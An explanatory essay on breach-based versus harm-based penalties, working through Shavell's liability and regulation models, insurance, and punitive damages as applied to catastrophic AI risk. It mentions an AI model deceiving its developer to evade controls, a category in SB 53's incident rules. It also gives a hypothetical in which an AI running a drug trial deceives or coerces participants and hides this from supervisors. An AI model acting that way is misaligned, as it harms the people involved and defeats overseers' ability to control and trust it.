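# Penalising safety violations before any harm occurs, as a deterrent against catastrophe

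## What it means to penalise a breach before anyone is harmed

Some government penalties for dangerous conduct apply only once the conduct has injured someone or damaged something. Others, such as a speeding ticket or a fine for a blocked fire exit, apply as soon as someone breaks a safety rule, whether or not harm follows. The choice between these approaches matters most where a single failure could do more damage than anyone could pay for afterwards. Nuclear power is the standard example, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere now worry about the most capable AI systems for a similar reason.

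Suppose the law requires two hotels to install sprinklers, and neither has done so. An inspector notices at the first hotel, and the owner pays a fine for the missing sprinklers although there has never been a fire. Nobody inspects the second hotel, and its owner pays only for the harm done when the hotel burns and injured guests sue.

In May 2024, fire officers on a routine visit to the Hind Hotel in Wellingborough, a town in the English Midlands, found an alarm fault that may have dated back to 2021. They served an enforcement notice (a formal order to put things right), returned in September and found that the owners had not complied. In November 2025, magistrates fined the company £75,000. According to Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Prosecution results in Wellingborough hotel being fined £75k for fire safety failures* (2025), the company's offence was ignoring the notice,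 so the case did not depend on a fire having occurred.

A fire at the MGM Grand hotel near Las Vegas killed 85 people in November 1980. The restaurant where it started and the casino had no sprinklers because a county building inspector had exempted them from the sprinkler rule, so nobody could have fined the owners for breaking it. A full sprinkler system would have cost $192,000, while the lawsuits that followed the fire sought more than $2 billion.

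### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sorted the methods of law enforcement partly by whether the state steps in before an act, after the act, or after the harm. He did so first in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and then at more length in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003).

**Prevention** means stepping in before an act, usually by making it impossible. For example, a town fences its reservoir so that nobody can pollute it, a regulator refuses permission to run a nuclear plant, or a police officer takes the gun from someone about to fire it. Prevention does not depend on what the person fears or how carefully they weigh the consequences.

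A **breach-based penalty** is a sanction the state imposes after someone breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows. In Shavell's example, a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a regulation requires is fined even if no fire occurs. The fine gets sprinklers installed only if hotel owners expect it and would rather install them than pay.

A **harm-based penalty** applies only after damage occurs. Compensation after an accident is the main example, and a fine that depends on the amount of oil spilled would be another. Many legal systems mix the approaches. Shooting at someone and missing is a crime, but murder carries a longer sentence, and the difference between the two sentences is harm-based.

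Economists usually call a breach-based penalty an "act-based sanction", a slightly wider term that also covers a charge on a risky act that breaks no rule. Other writers prefer "ex ante" and "ex post", Latin for before and after the event, which can be wider still. The Regulatory Review, summarising an article by the Georgetown law professor Brian Galle, uses "ex ante" for both penalties and taxes that polluters pay up front. A pollution tax is a price for polluting, so a company that pays it may continue, whereas a company fined for a missing alarm still has to install one.

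*Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski, 2016) points out that the distinction between penalising a breach and penalising the resulting harm matters only when harm is uncertain. If every hotel without sprinklers burned down within the week, a fine for the omission and a fine for the fire would penalise the same owners. Most of these hotels do not burn down, so most of their careless owners never face a penalty based on harm.

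### Licences, injunctions, attempts and negligence

Breach-based penalties are easy to confuse with several other legal tools that also apply before harm occurs or address the same careless conduct.

Licensing is a preventive measure. In 2026 Delhi's fire service refused fire certificates to more than 15 establishments, including hotels and guesthouses, after inspectors found broken pumps, missing exit signs and staircases that were too narrow, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi Fire Services denies fire certificates to 15 hotels, guest houses*. Refusing a certificate is meant to keep people out of an unsafe building, not to fine the owner. But an owner can ignore a refusal, so a licensing system usually also needs a breach-based penalty to enforce its decisions.

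Authorities used both prevention and breach-based penalties at the Falstaff Hotel in Leamington Spa. Fire officers issued a notice prohibiting the use of bedrooms in one zone, where the alarm was out of action. The notice failed as prevention because the hotel kept using the rooms, with guests or staff occupying 47 rooms in the zone across 12 dates before the alarm was repaired. Warwickshire County Council's *Falstaff Hotel fines for hotel owners who breached fire safety regulations* (2021) reports that two companies later admitted 38 fire safety charges between them and received breach-based fines of £212,000 and £150,000.

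An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, or occasionally to start. In Shavell's example, a court can order a neighbour to give up ferocious dogs before they bite anyone. The neighbour loses the dogs but faces a fine only for defying the order. In Shavell's scheme, private parties seek injunctions and public officials enforce safety regulations. But officials can seek injunctions too, which has caused some confusion in the debate over AI. In an August letter to California's governor about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that never became law, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) counted the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm as a form of "pre-harm enforcement". The phrase therefore covers any official action against a company before damage happens, not just penalties.

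The law of attempts is a closer analogy. Someone who picks an empty pocket has harmed nobody but is still guilty of a crime. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) explains that punishing failures as well as successes raises the chance of punishment for anyone planning a harmful act, and this reasoning applies directly to safety rules. Punishing attempts also takes little extra effort, since police who are already looking for successful thieves come across unsuccessful ones. An attempt differs from a safety breach in its aim. The pickpocket meant to steal a wallet, while the hotel owner did not want a fire and most likely hoped there would never be one.

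Negligence is the hardest to distinguish from a safety breach, because the same conduct can be both. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and a building owner who leaves out sprinklers may well have done that. But tort law, which lets injured people sue those who injured them, imposes no liability for negligence until harm occurs, however long the owner has been careless.

Shavell thinks tort law has a good reason to wait until someone is harmed. People drive badly and leave ice on the pavement millions of times a day, and this rarely causes harm. Courts that tried to penalise every instance would have to judge how dangerous each one was without an accident to go by, and Shavell guesses that they would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now. Safety regulators avoid this caseload by being selective. They make rules about sprinklers and exit signs, where the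 benefit is fairly clear and an inspector can check quickly, but mostly don't regulate things like how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. The two bodies of law also overlap. A hotel can pay a fine for missing sprinklers and damages after a fire, and an owner who has obeyed every regulation can still lose a lawsuit.

### Some borderline cases

A breach-based penalty is triggered by a breach of the rules, even if it is imposed after someone has been harmed. In May 2025 a fire in Hastings trapped three residents, who suffered smoke inhalation. In October 2026 a court fined Gareth Reed, the director of the agency that had managed the property, £12,500 and the company another £7,500. The fines would not have arisen without the fire, which brought the inspectors. But Landlord Knowledge's *Hastings agency boss fined £24,500 after ignoring fire inspectors* reports that the offence was failing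 to hand over documents the inspectors had demanded, so the penalties were breach-based.

A fine for failing to report an incident works the same way. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI enacted in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A large developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute. Whether the penalty can apply before anyone is harmed depends on what counts as an incident. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth is an AI model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents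 that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. A law can therefore penalise the breach of a rule, even though the rule applies only after somebody has been injured.

Health and safety law in England and Wales combines the two in another way, by penalising the breach itself and allowing courts to increase the penalty if the breach caused harm. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts there, says "The offence is in creating a risk of harm", so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone was hurt. To set the fine, the court places the offence in one of four categories, based on how serious the possible harm was and how likely. If the breach was also a significant cause of actual harm, the court must consider a higher category or a substantially higher fine within the same one. For a large organisation with a high degree of blame, moving from the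 second-highest category to the highest raises the starting point from £1.1 million to £2.4 million.

### Deterrence in numbers

In February 2026, a judge sentenced two companies and an individual over failings that an inspection had found at a building in Nuneaton. The judge called it "a fire safety disaster waiting to happen", according to Warwickshire County Council's *Warwickshire companies prosecuted for breaching fire safety*. Economists express the same idea as **expected harm**, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. In Shavell's example, an act with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of damage has an expected harm of $100. That figure is the same whether or not the damage happens, which is why a penalty for the act alone can make sense.

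The **expected penalty** is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that the state imposes it. If one in five offenders pays a $1,000 fine, the expected penalty is $200.

**Deterrence** means discouraging conduct through the expectation of a sanction. In the simplest model, people break a rule if they gain more from the breach than the expected penalty. Suppose a hotel would save $150 by skipping an alarm test, and the fine for skipping it is $1,000. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected penalty is $200 and the owner does the test. If inspectors become scarcer and catch only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $100 and the owner skips the test, even though the fine hasn't changed.

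The model assumes that people care only about average losses. Shavell notes that cautious people respond more to a large, unlikely fine than to a small, likely one. For example, a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 worries them more than a 40 per cent chance of losing $500, though both average $200. The model also assumes that people know the odds, but hotel owners may have only a vague idea of how often inspectors visit.

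### Two meanings of "deterrence"

For Shavell, any threatened sanction can deter, whether it is imposed for a breach or for actual harm. Some participants in the debate over AI law use "deterrence" more narrowly. In a July letter to the California Assembly about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", by which it meant holding companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take. In this usage, deterrence comes from liability after the event, and a fine for a breach is closer to supervision.

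The two meanings can easily mislead a reader who moves between the economics and the policy letters, because someone who favours "deterrence" in the narrow sense may oppose most of the penalties an economist would call deterrents. The contrast was also less sharp in Anthropic's proposals than in the slogan. The July letter would have kept enforcement before harm for companies that failed to publish or implement a safety plan or made materially false statements about it, and for imminent catastrophic risks. The following year Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, under which a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own plan. The economists' wide meaning is more useful because it leaves open which threat deters better.

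Whether to penalise a breach before anyone is harmed depends on three questions. The first is when the threat of having to pay for harm deters too little, making a penalty for the breach itself necessary. The second is whether anyone can write a rule that identifies the dangerous conduct, especially in a field where experts still disagree about what is safe. The third is whether officials will find the breach and impose the penalty before anything has gone wrong.

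## Why liability for harm weakens when the harm could be catastrophic

*The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006) shows that if offenders care only about average gains and losses, as the simplest economic model assumes, the state can deter them equally well by fining a dangerous act or by waiting and fining the harm. Fining the act just means punishing more people with smaller sanctions.

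Suppose a thousand hotels have no sprinklers, and each has a 1 per cent chance this year of a fire that would do $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000 per hotel. The state could fine all thousand owners $10,000 each, or wait for the ten or so fires and charge the owner of each hotel that burns $1 million. Either way, an owner who skips the sprinklers expects to lose $10,000, so both penalties give the same incentive to install them.

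*The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) derives the fine for a harmful act and the fine for the harm itself. Let d be the chance that the state catches an offender, r the chance that the act causes harm, and h the size of the harm. A fine for the act should be r·h/d, so that the offender expects to pay r·h, the expected harm. A fine for the harm should be h/d, which is larger by a factor of 1/r because the offender pays it only if harm occurs. If offenders think harm is half as likely as officials do, officials can maintain the same deterrence by doubling the harm-based fine.

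Uncertainty about harm does not by itself justify a breach-based penalty. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Obidzinski adds risk aversion and offenders' efforts to avoid punishment.

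Waiting for harm is usually cheaper than inspecting for violations. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives an example in which the average party has about 3 chances in 10,000 of causing an accident. If the liability system costs $200 per accident, that is about six cents per party, and an inspection would probably cost more. Shavell concedes that random checks could narrow the gap. The difference in cost also matters much less when only a few companies could cause a disaster, since inspecting a handful of nuclear plants costs little compared with the expected harm from an unsafe one.

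Risk aversion adds little to the case for penalising violations before harm occurs. Cautious people respond more to a large, unlikely penalty, so waiting for harm deters them better, if anything, as long as they can afford to pay. The larger penalty is objectionable because it exposes people to the risk of ruin. Efforts to avoid punishment can weaken either kind of penalty. The case for early penalties therefore rests on ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit, and knowledge.

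### How much care a company takes

Shavell's 1983 model combines ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one formula. A party spends x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·h

The best level of care is the point at which one more dollar spent on care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm.

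The party does a different sum. It has assets of y, and victims sue with probability q. It can't pay more than it owns, so an accident costs it either h or y, whichever is smaller, and only if somebody sues. It therefore minimises:

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

The two formulas differ only in that q·min{h, y} replaces h, where q is the probability of a lawsuit, h is the harm, and y is the most the party can pay. If a lawsuit is certain and the party can pay in full, the formulas coincide and liability leads the party to take the right amount of care. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care, choosing the level that would be right for a smaller accident.

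A numerical example in the same paper illustrates the shortfall in care. Shavell assumes that every $10 spent on care divides the chance of an accident by about 2.7. Consider a party that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000, and would be sued half the time. It behaves as if the harm were only $30,000. By Shavell's formula, it spends about $80 on care instead of the optimal $92. Spending $12 too little more than triples the chance of an accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000.

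As the possible harm h grows, society would want the party to take more care, but the party's own calculation stops changing once h exceeds its assets, y. A party with $60,000 spends the same $80 on care whether its accident would cost $100,000 or $100 billion.

### Rules, liability or both

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator has to set one standard for everybody because it knows how possible harm varies across the group but not how much harm any particular party could do. Its best option is to require the level of care that would suit the average party. In the example, possible harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard is $86.12 of care. That is too much for parties that could do less than the average harm of $55,000 and too little for those that could do more.

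A single regulatory standard can't suit every party when they could cause different amounts of harm. Liability avoids this problem because each party knows how much harm it could cause and adjusts its precautions accordingly. But regulation works better than liability when parties have few enough assets, when they are likely enough to escape a lawsuit, or when they are so alike that a single standard suits nearly all of them.

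The state can also use both. Each party must then meet the standard and pay for any harm it does, so it takes whichever level of care is higher. This lets the regulator relax the standard, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous parties above it anyway. Shavell worked out three cases:

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Parties whose care the standard changes |
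|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

The bottom row is the closest to a catastrophe. Liability is so weak there that adding it leads no party to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can't safely relax the standard. Shavell suggests that the law in practice often sets minimal safety rules and relies on liability to induce any further precautions. On this model, that approach is reasonable for restaurants but poor for nuclear plants.

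I would be wrong to read this as a reason to abolish liability for nuclear operators, though.

In the model, each party can cause only one size of accident. A real operator can also cause smaller ones, such as spilling a drum of solvent, and the threat of a lawsuit still deters those.

Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) had already treated the choice between regulation and liability as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen wrote in the 1987 working-paper version of *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the usual advice was to pick whichever policy cost less to administer. They thought Shavell's case for using both depended too heavily on companies going bankrupt or escaping lawsuits. They added that companies often don't know what a court will count as reasonable care, which is another reason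 to use both.

In Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's model, extra care makes an accident less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the company at fault. A company with a fairly good idea of the court's standard may take more care than it should, to be safe. If it has very little idea, a bit more care hardly changes its chances in court, and it may escape blame even if it was careless, so it tends to take too little care. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology. The published version (1990) concludes that safety regulation can correct these errors. This argument applies even to a company rich enough to pay for any harm it might cause.

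Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that courts could make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages, for instance by doubling them if only half of victims sue. If they do and all parties are equally wealthy, combining liability with regulation is never better than using the more effective one alone. Schmitz found that the combination helps when wealth varies, because the regulatory standard controls the poor parties while liability controls the rich ones. This dispute matters little for catastrophes, because Schmitz also concludes that regulation alone is best when every party's assets are far below the harm it could do.

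Shavell's model does not by itself justify penalties. Parties in the model must meet the standard before they can take part, so nobody breaks it. Real companies do break rules, and one with too little money to fear a lawsuit might also have too little to fear a fine.

### What a judgment-proof company can still lose

A party is **judgment-proof** if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe. Safety rules help with the underspending, but a utility that obeys every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still build a plant that isn't worth the danger.

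A fine for a risky act can deter people when the threat of a lawsuit over the harm would not, because the fine can be much smaller. Shavell's example is an act with a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, which makes the expected harm 100. Suppose the act brings someone a benefit of 50. If they pay only when harm occurs, liability deters them only if they have assets of at least 500, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. Someone with 400 expects to lose 40, and goes ahead. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself would deter anyone with at least 50 to lose.

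The tenfold difference comes from the 10 per cent chance of harm. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, it would be a thousandfold.

Suppose a company with assets of $5 billion can save $50 million by skipping a safety measure, but skipping it creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $400 billion. The expected harm is $400 million, eight times what the company saves. But the company can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected liability is at most $5 million, and it skips the measure. Liability would deter the company only if it had at least $50 billion to lose.

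The company could, however, pay a fine equal to the whole expected harm, since $400 million is only 8 per cent of its assets. A smaller fine would also deter it, because any certain fine above $50 million makes skipping the measure more expensive than taking it. If inspectors miss some breaches, the fine has to be larger, but the company has $5 billion with which to pay it.

The conclusion holds for a wide range of probabilities, not only the invented figure of 0.1 per cent. Skipping the measure is bad for society if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 8,000, but liability deters the company only if the chance is above 1 in 100. Between those two figures, the company gains by taking a risk that is bad for society. In a real case nobody would know the probability exactly, but a regulator can still set an effective fine if it knows that the risk is within this range and roughly how much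 the company would save.

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on both its wealth and the size of the harm. A company with $1 trillion could pay for the $400 billion catastrophe, so it would face the full expected liability of $400 million and would take the precaution without any fine. The assumption that a company couldn't pay for the harm is therefore more plausible for a small company with a dangerous product than for a very large one, unless the possible harm exceeds the large company's assets too.

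A company's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays nothing if it took reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence therefore gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. By the formula from the 1983 example, if a lawsuit were certain, a company would take full care under negligence once its assets reached about 37 per cent of the possible harm, compared with 100 per cent under strict liability. The company in the catastrophe example has assets of only 1.25 per cent of the harm, so it wouldn't take full care even under negligence.

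These calculations count only money. Directors may also fear disgrace, or feel a moral duty not to endanger people, and Shavell accepts that such motives reduce the need for legal sanctions. Some directors would die in the catastrophe themselves, which gives them a reason to take care, but each has only one life at stake, while the decision may put millions of other people at risk.

### When nobody can sue

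Even a company that could pay for the harm it causes may never have to. Shavell's examples include a lung cancer that might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Other harms appear only decades later, or are spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. All of these lower q, the probability in the model that a company is sued for harm it causes.

Raising damages to compensate, as Schmitz suggests, works only while the company can pay them. If victims of the $400 billion catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of winning a claim, the company's expected liability would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. Doubling the damages wouldn't raise it again, because the company couldn't pay even the original sum.

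In the worst catastrophes, there might be no victims left to sue, or no working courts. In the model, this is the case where q is zero. Liability then gives a party no reason to take care, however rich it is, so the trillion-dollar company is no safer than the small one. A breach-based penalty avoids this problem because officials can impose it before a catastrophe, while the courts still work.

Money also cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines cases in which potential victims can affect their own exposure to a risk. It finds that when the law can compensate them only partly, relying on negligence liability alone is inefficient and combining it with regulation may be best. This result applies only loosely to a global catastrophe, which people could do little to avoid.

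### When the company underestimates the danger

Liability can also fail because a company doesn't realise how dangerous its conduct is. Shavell extended the 1983 model to cover this by adding a component of harm that only the regulator knows. This component could be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and the parties plan for the average, $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the hidden component is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is zero, the parties are already careful enough and no standard is necessary.

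This premise is weaker than the others. A regulator that knows about a hidden danger can often just tell people, as Shavell notes in discussing an insecticide that causes cancer, although explaining a technical risk may be difficult or expensive. Where the company knows more than the regulator, Shavell treats its better knowledge as a reason to wait for harm instead, since the harm is evidence that the conduct was dangerous.

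### No second trial

Waiting for evidence from accidents is tolerable when they are small and frequent. Lawsuits over hotel fires compensate victims and frighten owners. Courts, insurers and other owners also learn from these cases which precautions failed, and can use that knowledge to prevent the next fire. A society has no such chance after a catastrophe that destroys it or leaves it permanently worse off.

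Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes, partly because legal threats are too weak, which he calls "underdeterrence". Other causes include the difficulty of imagining events nobody remembers and numbness towards very large numbers of victims. He contrasts these catastrophes with the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more. Societies can learn from experience to work together and stop that overuse.

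*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of the argument from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, says that the best case for precaution rests on the inability to learn from experience rather than on uncertainty. Many ordinary products also carry uncertain risks. A society can sell a new type of ladder without knowing exactly how many people it will injure, then count the injuries and change the design, but it can't learn this way from a disaster it doesn't survive.

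Shavell's model doesn't include the argument from irreversibility. It assumes that people already know how care affects the probability of an accident, so they have nothing to learn from one. Irreversibility is therefore a separate reason to act early, and it would apply even to a company that could pay for all the harm and was certain to be sued.

Liability may also deter less when no catastrophe has yet occurred. Companies judge a legal threat partly by what has happened to others, and they will not have seen another company held liable for a catastrophe. Fines for safety breaches give them examples of enforcement. Garoupa and Obidzinski find that breach-based penalties punish more people, which could be useful here, although it looks like a disadvantage in the simple model.

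The argument is weaker if large failures start in the same way as small ones, because people can then learn a good deal from near misses and smaller accidents. An inability to learn is also a reason for early action, but not specifically for fines. If one breach could cause an irreversible disaster, a fine that deters 99 companies out of 100 may not be enough, and refusing permission for the activity could be safer. Regulators also have to choose their rules without having seen the accident they are trying to prevent.

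## Insurance, deposits and penalties for smaller harms as alternatives

Some economists and lawyers would rather reform liability law than write safety rules for accidents that have never happened. A company that has to pay for the danger it creates has a reason to look for ways to reduce that danger, including ways no regulator knows about. The main proposals would make the company buy insurance, pay extra after a smaller accident, or hand over a deposit before it starts a risky activity.

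### Compulsory insurance

A liability insurer pays the victims when its customer causes an accident, so it sets the premium according to how likely and how large their claims are. The customer therefore pays for the risk every year, even if nobody ever sues, and a hotel with sprinklers pays less. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* points out that once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the savings from every accident avoided. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the hotel and insist on precautions.

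A company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would go towards protecting its victims and not its own assets. The law therefore has to make the insurance compulsory.

Two American law professors disagreed about how much this achieves. In *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015), Galle argued that scholars had overlooked the costs of waiting for harm, especially when companies have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose only what they invested. Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan replied in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016).

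Galle and Logue both accept that when a company couldn't pay for the harm, a tax or a safety order beforehand deters better than liability afterwards. They disagree mostly about richer companies. Galle argues that their managers may ignore a penalty that comes after they have left, and that companies may lobby to abolish it before it is due. Logue concedes the point about managers but thinks compulsory insurance could solve it, since the premium is due while they are still in charge. In response to the lobbying argument, Logue cites workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without a new vote by legislators and has survived employers' attempts to weaken it.

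Galle doubts that insurers would make managers care about the distant future, because banks also lose money when a lawsuit ruins a borrower, yet they do little to make borrowers careful. Logue answers that a ruinous lawsuit is one of many reasons a loan might go bad, whereas covering lawsuits is a liability insurer's whole business.

Galle and Logue also disagreed about prices. A regulator who charges companies before any harm may know only the average risk, and so charge careful and careless companies the same. Galle's simulations suggested that sorting companies into a few groups removes most of this error, since using three prices instead of one cut the waste to about a quarter. Logue replied that insurers have sorted customers this way for years, and that competition pushes them to do it accurately.

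Logue's reply is persuasive for ordinary accidents. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, and probably know more than a government department. But no insurer has claims data for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Compulsory insurance still needs breach-based penalties. Logue acknowledges that requiring insurance is a form of regulation before harm. Driving uninsured is an offence even if the driver hits no one, and a company that ignored an insurance requirement would have to face a similar penalty. But compulsory insurance lets officials enforce one rule that is easy to check and leave the detailed precautions to insurers.

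Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian report about AI policy, objects to the idea that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. If victims can't sue a company, its insurer has no claims to prevent.

Observers disagree about how much insurers have improved computer security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password, a standard defence against cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that liability is the best way to make AI safe.

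The main problem with insuring against catastrophes is that policies are too small. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, says the largest policies are usually around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculates that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use.

An insurer has no reason to charge for losses above the limit of its policy. In the earlier example, a company with $5 billion could save $50 million by skipping a safety measure, but doing so would carry a 0.1 per cent chance of a $400 billion catastrophe. If it skipped the measure, a $10 billion policy would cost it roughly $10 million more. This is twice what it would expect to lose without insurance but less than the $50 million it would save, so it would still skip the measure.

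### The nuclear model, and who pays above the cap

The nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying that industry's liability system to developers of the most capable AI models. It would cover events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so developers would pay however careful they had been, and exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses using its model. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

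Trout argues that capping developers' liability well above their assets, and making insurance compulsory, would put more money at stake than there is now, because bankruptcy already limits what developers can lose. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Trout also suspects that a cap much above roughly $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. Even a $200 billion cap would be twenty times the largest insurance policies Weil describes.

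Trout expects insurers to act almost as regulators. Insurers often hesitate to pay for safety research because competitors can copy the results, but a risk this large would force them to pool their money, which removes the competition. In the United States, a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers nuclear operators' liability to the public. It sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators.

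Insurance might also restrain the developers who most underestimate the danger, because insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk. Those developers may be the ones who get furthest ahead.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up the American nuclear liability system, the public in effect bears the losses above the cap. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks this makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe by other means, but nobody yet knows which rules would make a very capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

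*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the risks private insurers can't, and charge developers a fee for each training run based on its risk. American nuclear operators also paid the government for cover, but it set each plant's fee at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully didn't reduce the fee.

To price the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted. In theory, people then earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most others do too. Developers would still want to lower their own fees, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's estimate when calculating what that developer owes.

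Developers would pay the fee whether or not anything went wrong, so this scheme is hard to call a repair of harm-based law. Trout accepts that it is a kind of tax. A government couldn't compensate anyone after a disaster that destroyed society, so against that danger the fee would help only by making developers more careful and funding safety research.

Another proposal would make rival AI companies jointly pay whatever the responsible company could not (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Riskier companies would owe larger shares, and a formula might estimate risk from computing power and revenue. But those figures measure a company's size better than its care, a problem that also arose when nuclear plants were charged by their power output.

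### Charging a company for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil wants to make companies pay for a catastrophe in advance, while courts can still collect the money. He would do this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would charge the company for the larger risk as well.

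Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, doing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in all. A jury decides that deploying this system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

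Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share, here one hundredth. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury would cut the risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of the same measure over all the compensable harms. In the drug trial every plaintiff is alike, so EP/EA is 1 and S is $20 million.

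The $2 billion total is right only if the company was certain to cause some limited harm. If the drug-trial injuries had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's formula gives that figure if CT is the harm the company should have expected. But Weil suggests that juries could in practice use the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small. A $20 billion award would also be twice what Weil thinks an insurer will cover.

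Suppose the company that could save $50 million by skipping a safety measure would also create some chance of a limited accident, after which a court could take its entire $5 billion. The company would take the precaution if that chance were above about 1 per cent. In this example, then, Weil's proposal works if the limited accident is roughly ten times as likely as the catastrophe.

American law is a further obstacle because courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil doubts that judges will make the change on their own and is more hopeful that legislatures will.

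Trout also objects that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary wildly, and that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He also thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because what matters is how much companies expect to pay on average. This is a reasonable defence if regulators would have to make the same estimate, but a regulator setting a fine can often use a rougher one.

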